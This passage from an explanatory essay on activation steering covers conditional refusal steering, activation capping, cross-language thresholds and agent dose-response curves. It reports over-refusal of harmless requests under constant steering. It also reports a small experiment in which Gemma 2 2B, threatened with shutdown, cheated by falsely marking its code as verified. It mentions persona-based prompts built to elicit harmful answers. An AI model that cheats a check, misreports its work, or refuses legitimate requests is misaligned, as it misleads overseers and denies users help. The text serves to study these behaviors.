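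Shafran and Geva, by contrast, improved steering by restricting it to directions that affect the output. The two results are compatible if a good direction must have a clear effect on the output, with the same sign across inputs. Azizi and colleagues argue that the effects of sharp directions lack a consistent sign because later layers amplify them differently for each input.

### When to push

Constant steering adds the same vector at every token, even if the model is already behaving as intended. The adaptive method that moves activations into a Chinese-language basin avoids some of this unnecessary steering by skipping tokens whose activations already seem to be in the right basin. A simpler method is to steer only when the activation is on the wrong side of a threshold.

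An early version is conditional activation steering, from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses one vector, c, to decide whether to steer and another, v, to change the behavior. In simplified form, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and h′ = h otherwise,

where θ is the threshold. (At some layers the comparison runs the other way.) The researchers computed c from harmful and harmless prompts, and v from the openings of refusals and of helpful replies. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the training prompts. Once a prompt meets the condition, the steering stays on for the rest of the reply. Because the rule uses an angle, its boundary is a cone around c instead of a flat surface.

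Constant steering made the models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Conditional steering mostly avoided this:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

About half of the test prompts were harmful, so the tradeoff would be different in ordinary use. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the change in Qwen would stop about 45 more of the harmful requests but also turn away about 218 harmless ones. Conditional steering has the same base-rate problem as an alarm, but its false positives also change the response the user gets.

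Activation capping also steers a model only when a threshold is crossed, but it adjusts how strongly it steers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to keep chatbots in their usual helpful role. They asked three models to play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and subtracted the average activation during full role-play from the average during normal replies. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Conversations about coding kept the models near the normal end, while emotional conversations and ones about the model's own nature moved them away from it.

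If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the threshold, capping changes the activation to

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0).

In the two-number example from the first section, with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 and stays as it is. The activation (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4, so capping adds 0.6 times the direction and gives (1.36, 1.48), whose projection is exactly 2. The push is therefore never larger than the shortfall. (Despite the name, this sets a minimum, not a maximum.)

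Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from a large set of normal and role-playing replies, which is roughly where a normal reply lies. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a persona, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same kinds of scores, so the trade-off between reducing harm and preserving capabilities might be a little worse on new tests. The roughly 40% of harmful responses that remained show that a model can cause harm without leaving the normal range on this axis, or despite being pushed back into it.

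The threshold does not mark a boundary between harmful and harmless behavior. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question, the first-turn projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing an angel was about as far from its normal state as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers. Replies near the normal end were rarely harmful, so capping works by keeping the model in that region, though it also restricts some harmless behavior outside it.

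A threshold can also stop being selective when conditions change. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recorded Qwen3-32B's normal state in 31 languages. The state lay above the English-calibrated threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would shift activations even during ordinary replies, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. The researchers measured the position of the normal state but did not test how much capping would harm replies in those languages.

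The direction seems to transfer better than the threshold. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each language, and the cosines between these axes and the English one ranged from 0.38 (Swahili) to 0.91 (Spanish). Yet when they steered in nine languages, replacing a language's own axis with the English one typically changed the rate of harmful answers by only about 2 percentage points. A developer could therefore reuse a direction but still need to measure a new threshold.

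Steered behavior sometimes continues after the steering stops. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, 83% to 100% of replies stayed in Chinese after the experimenter stopped steering along the language neuron, while only 8% to 33% kept multiplying after steering along the arithmetic neuron stopped. The Chinese text already in the reply explains the difference. When Qwen received a Chinese opening as plain text, without steering, it continued in Chinese in 11 of 12 cases, compared with none of 12 after a normal opening. The experiment on refusal basins lacked this control. The result suggests that a behavior can continue after steering stops even if the activations don't have two stable states.

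### From chat to tool-using agents

Developers often tune steering in single-turn chat and then apply it to an agent that uses tools over many turns. It is tempting to describe the transfer by a single ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. But this ratio can depend heavily on the strength. Suppose the agent is already closer to the boundary than the chatbot is, so that the same dose-response curve applies with one unit less steering:

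| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the behavior in chat | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Rate of the behavior in the agent | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Increase in the agent divided by increase in chat | – | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Steering seems to work almost four times as well in the agent at a strength of 1, but slightly worse at a strength of 4. The two curves differ only in their position.

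Real models show the same pattern. Researchers recorded dose-response curves for six models, both in chat and inside agents. In all five cases where they could compare the curves, the agent amplified the effect of steering at one strength and weakened it at another. A sideways shift of the curve described the change better than a vertical stretch in every case. The midpoint moved to a higher strength in one case and a lower strength in the other four, so there is no general rule for correcting a strength chosen in chat. A strength that is safe in chat could be too weak in the agent, or push it well past the point where its behavior changes.

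Steering can also change an agent's behavior in more ways than it can change a chatbot's. For example, the vectors behind Yap's agency axis all made an agent ask fewer questions, but they differed in what the agent did instead.

### When a predictive direction also controls the behavior

*Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a small experiment in which predicting a behavior and controlling it did not go together. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post, so its results need more caution than most. Gemma 2 2B played a coding assistant that had failed seven times and faced shutdown after an eighth failure. It could cheat, for example by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified.

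The experimenter trained linear probes on Gemma's responses to predict cheating, then subtracted the probes' directions from the activations while the model wrote new responses. The average cheating rate did not change when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and fell by 9 percentage points when Claude Opus 4.7 judged them. Most of that fall came from a single condition. With only 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a 20-point change in any one of them.

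A direction derived from short stories about AI agents acting with and without permission worked better. Pushing against it lowered cheating in seven of nine conditions by 5 to 45 percentage points, with the largest drop from 65% to 20%. Gemma still completed every task in a harmless control. However, only Sonnet judged these responses, and the two judges' agreement about cheating was just 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

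The source of the directions is a likelier explanation for the results than the post's conclusion that adding a direction works while suppressing one does not. Pushing against the permission direction is also a kind of suppression, and it worked. The probes were trained on responses that already contained the cheating or the honest attempt, so they may have picked up the consequences of that choice, as the whole-run averages did in the two-route grid. The stories instead varied something that could influence the decision. Other probes in the experiment, trained on the prompt alone, were accurate within a condition but close to chance on a condition left out of training, which suggests they mostly recognized the condition.

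Better classification does not fix this. In Braun's hardest cases, a more flexible linear method could separate the two classes completely, although steering remained unreliable. (With 1,000 training activations of 4,096 numbers each, that separation was almost guaranteed.)

A direction can also control a behavior without looking important beforehand. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, the arithmetic neuron ranked last of 61 neurons by how much a tiny push would change the answer, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent on a similar measure. Both reliably switched the behavior once the push was large enough to cross a boundary. Formulas for small pushes, such as the one Shafran and Geva derived, describe the slope at the starting point, so they can miss a boundary farther away.

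A predictive direction is therefore most likely to control a behavior when it comes from a difference that existed before the behavior began, is consistent across individual examples, and affects later layers in the same way across inputs. Steering also has to switch the behavior before it makes the text incoherent. Even then, control can depend on the steering strength, the setting and the layer, as it does on the layer for Leckie and colleagues' direction for changes of category. The only way to find out whether a direction gives control is to try steering with it in the system that will use it.
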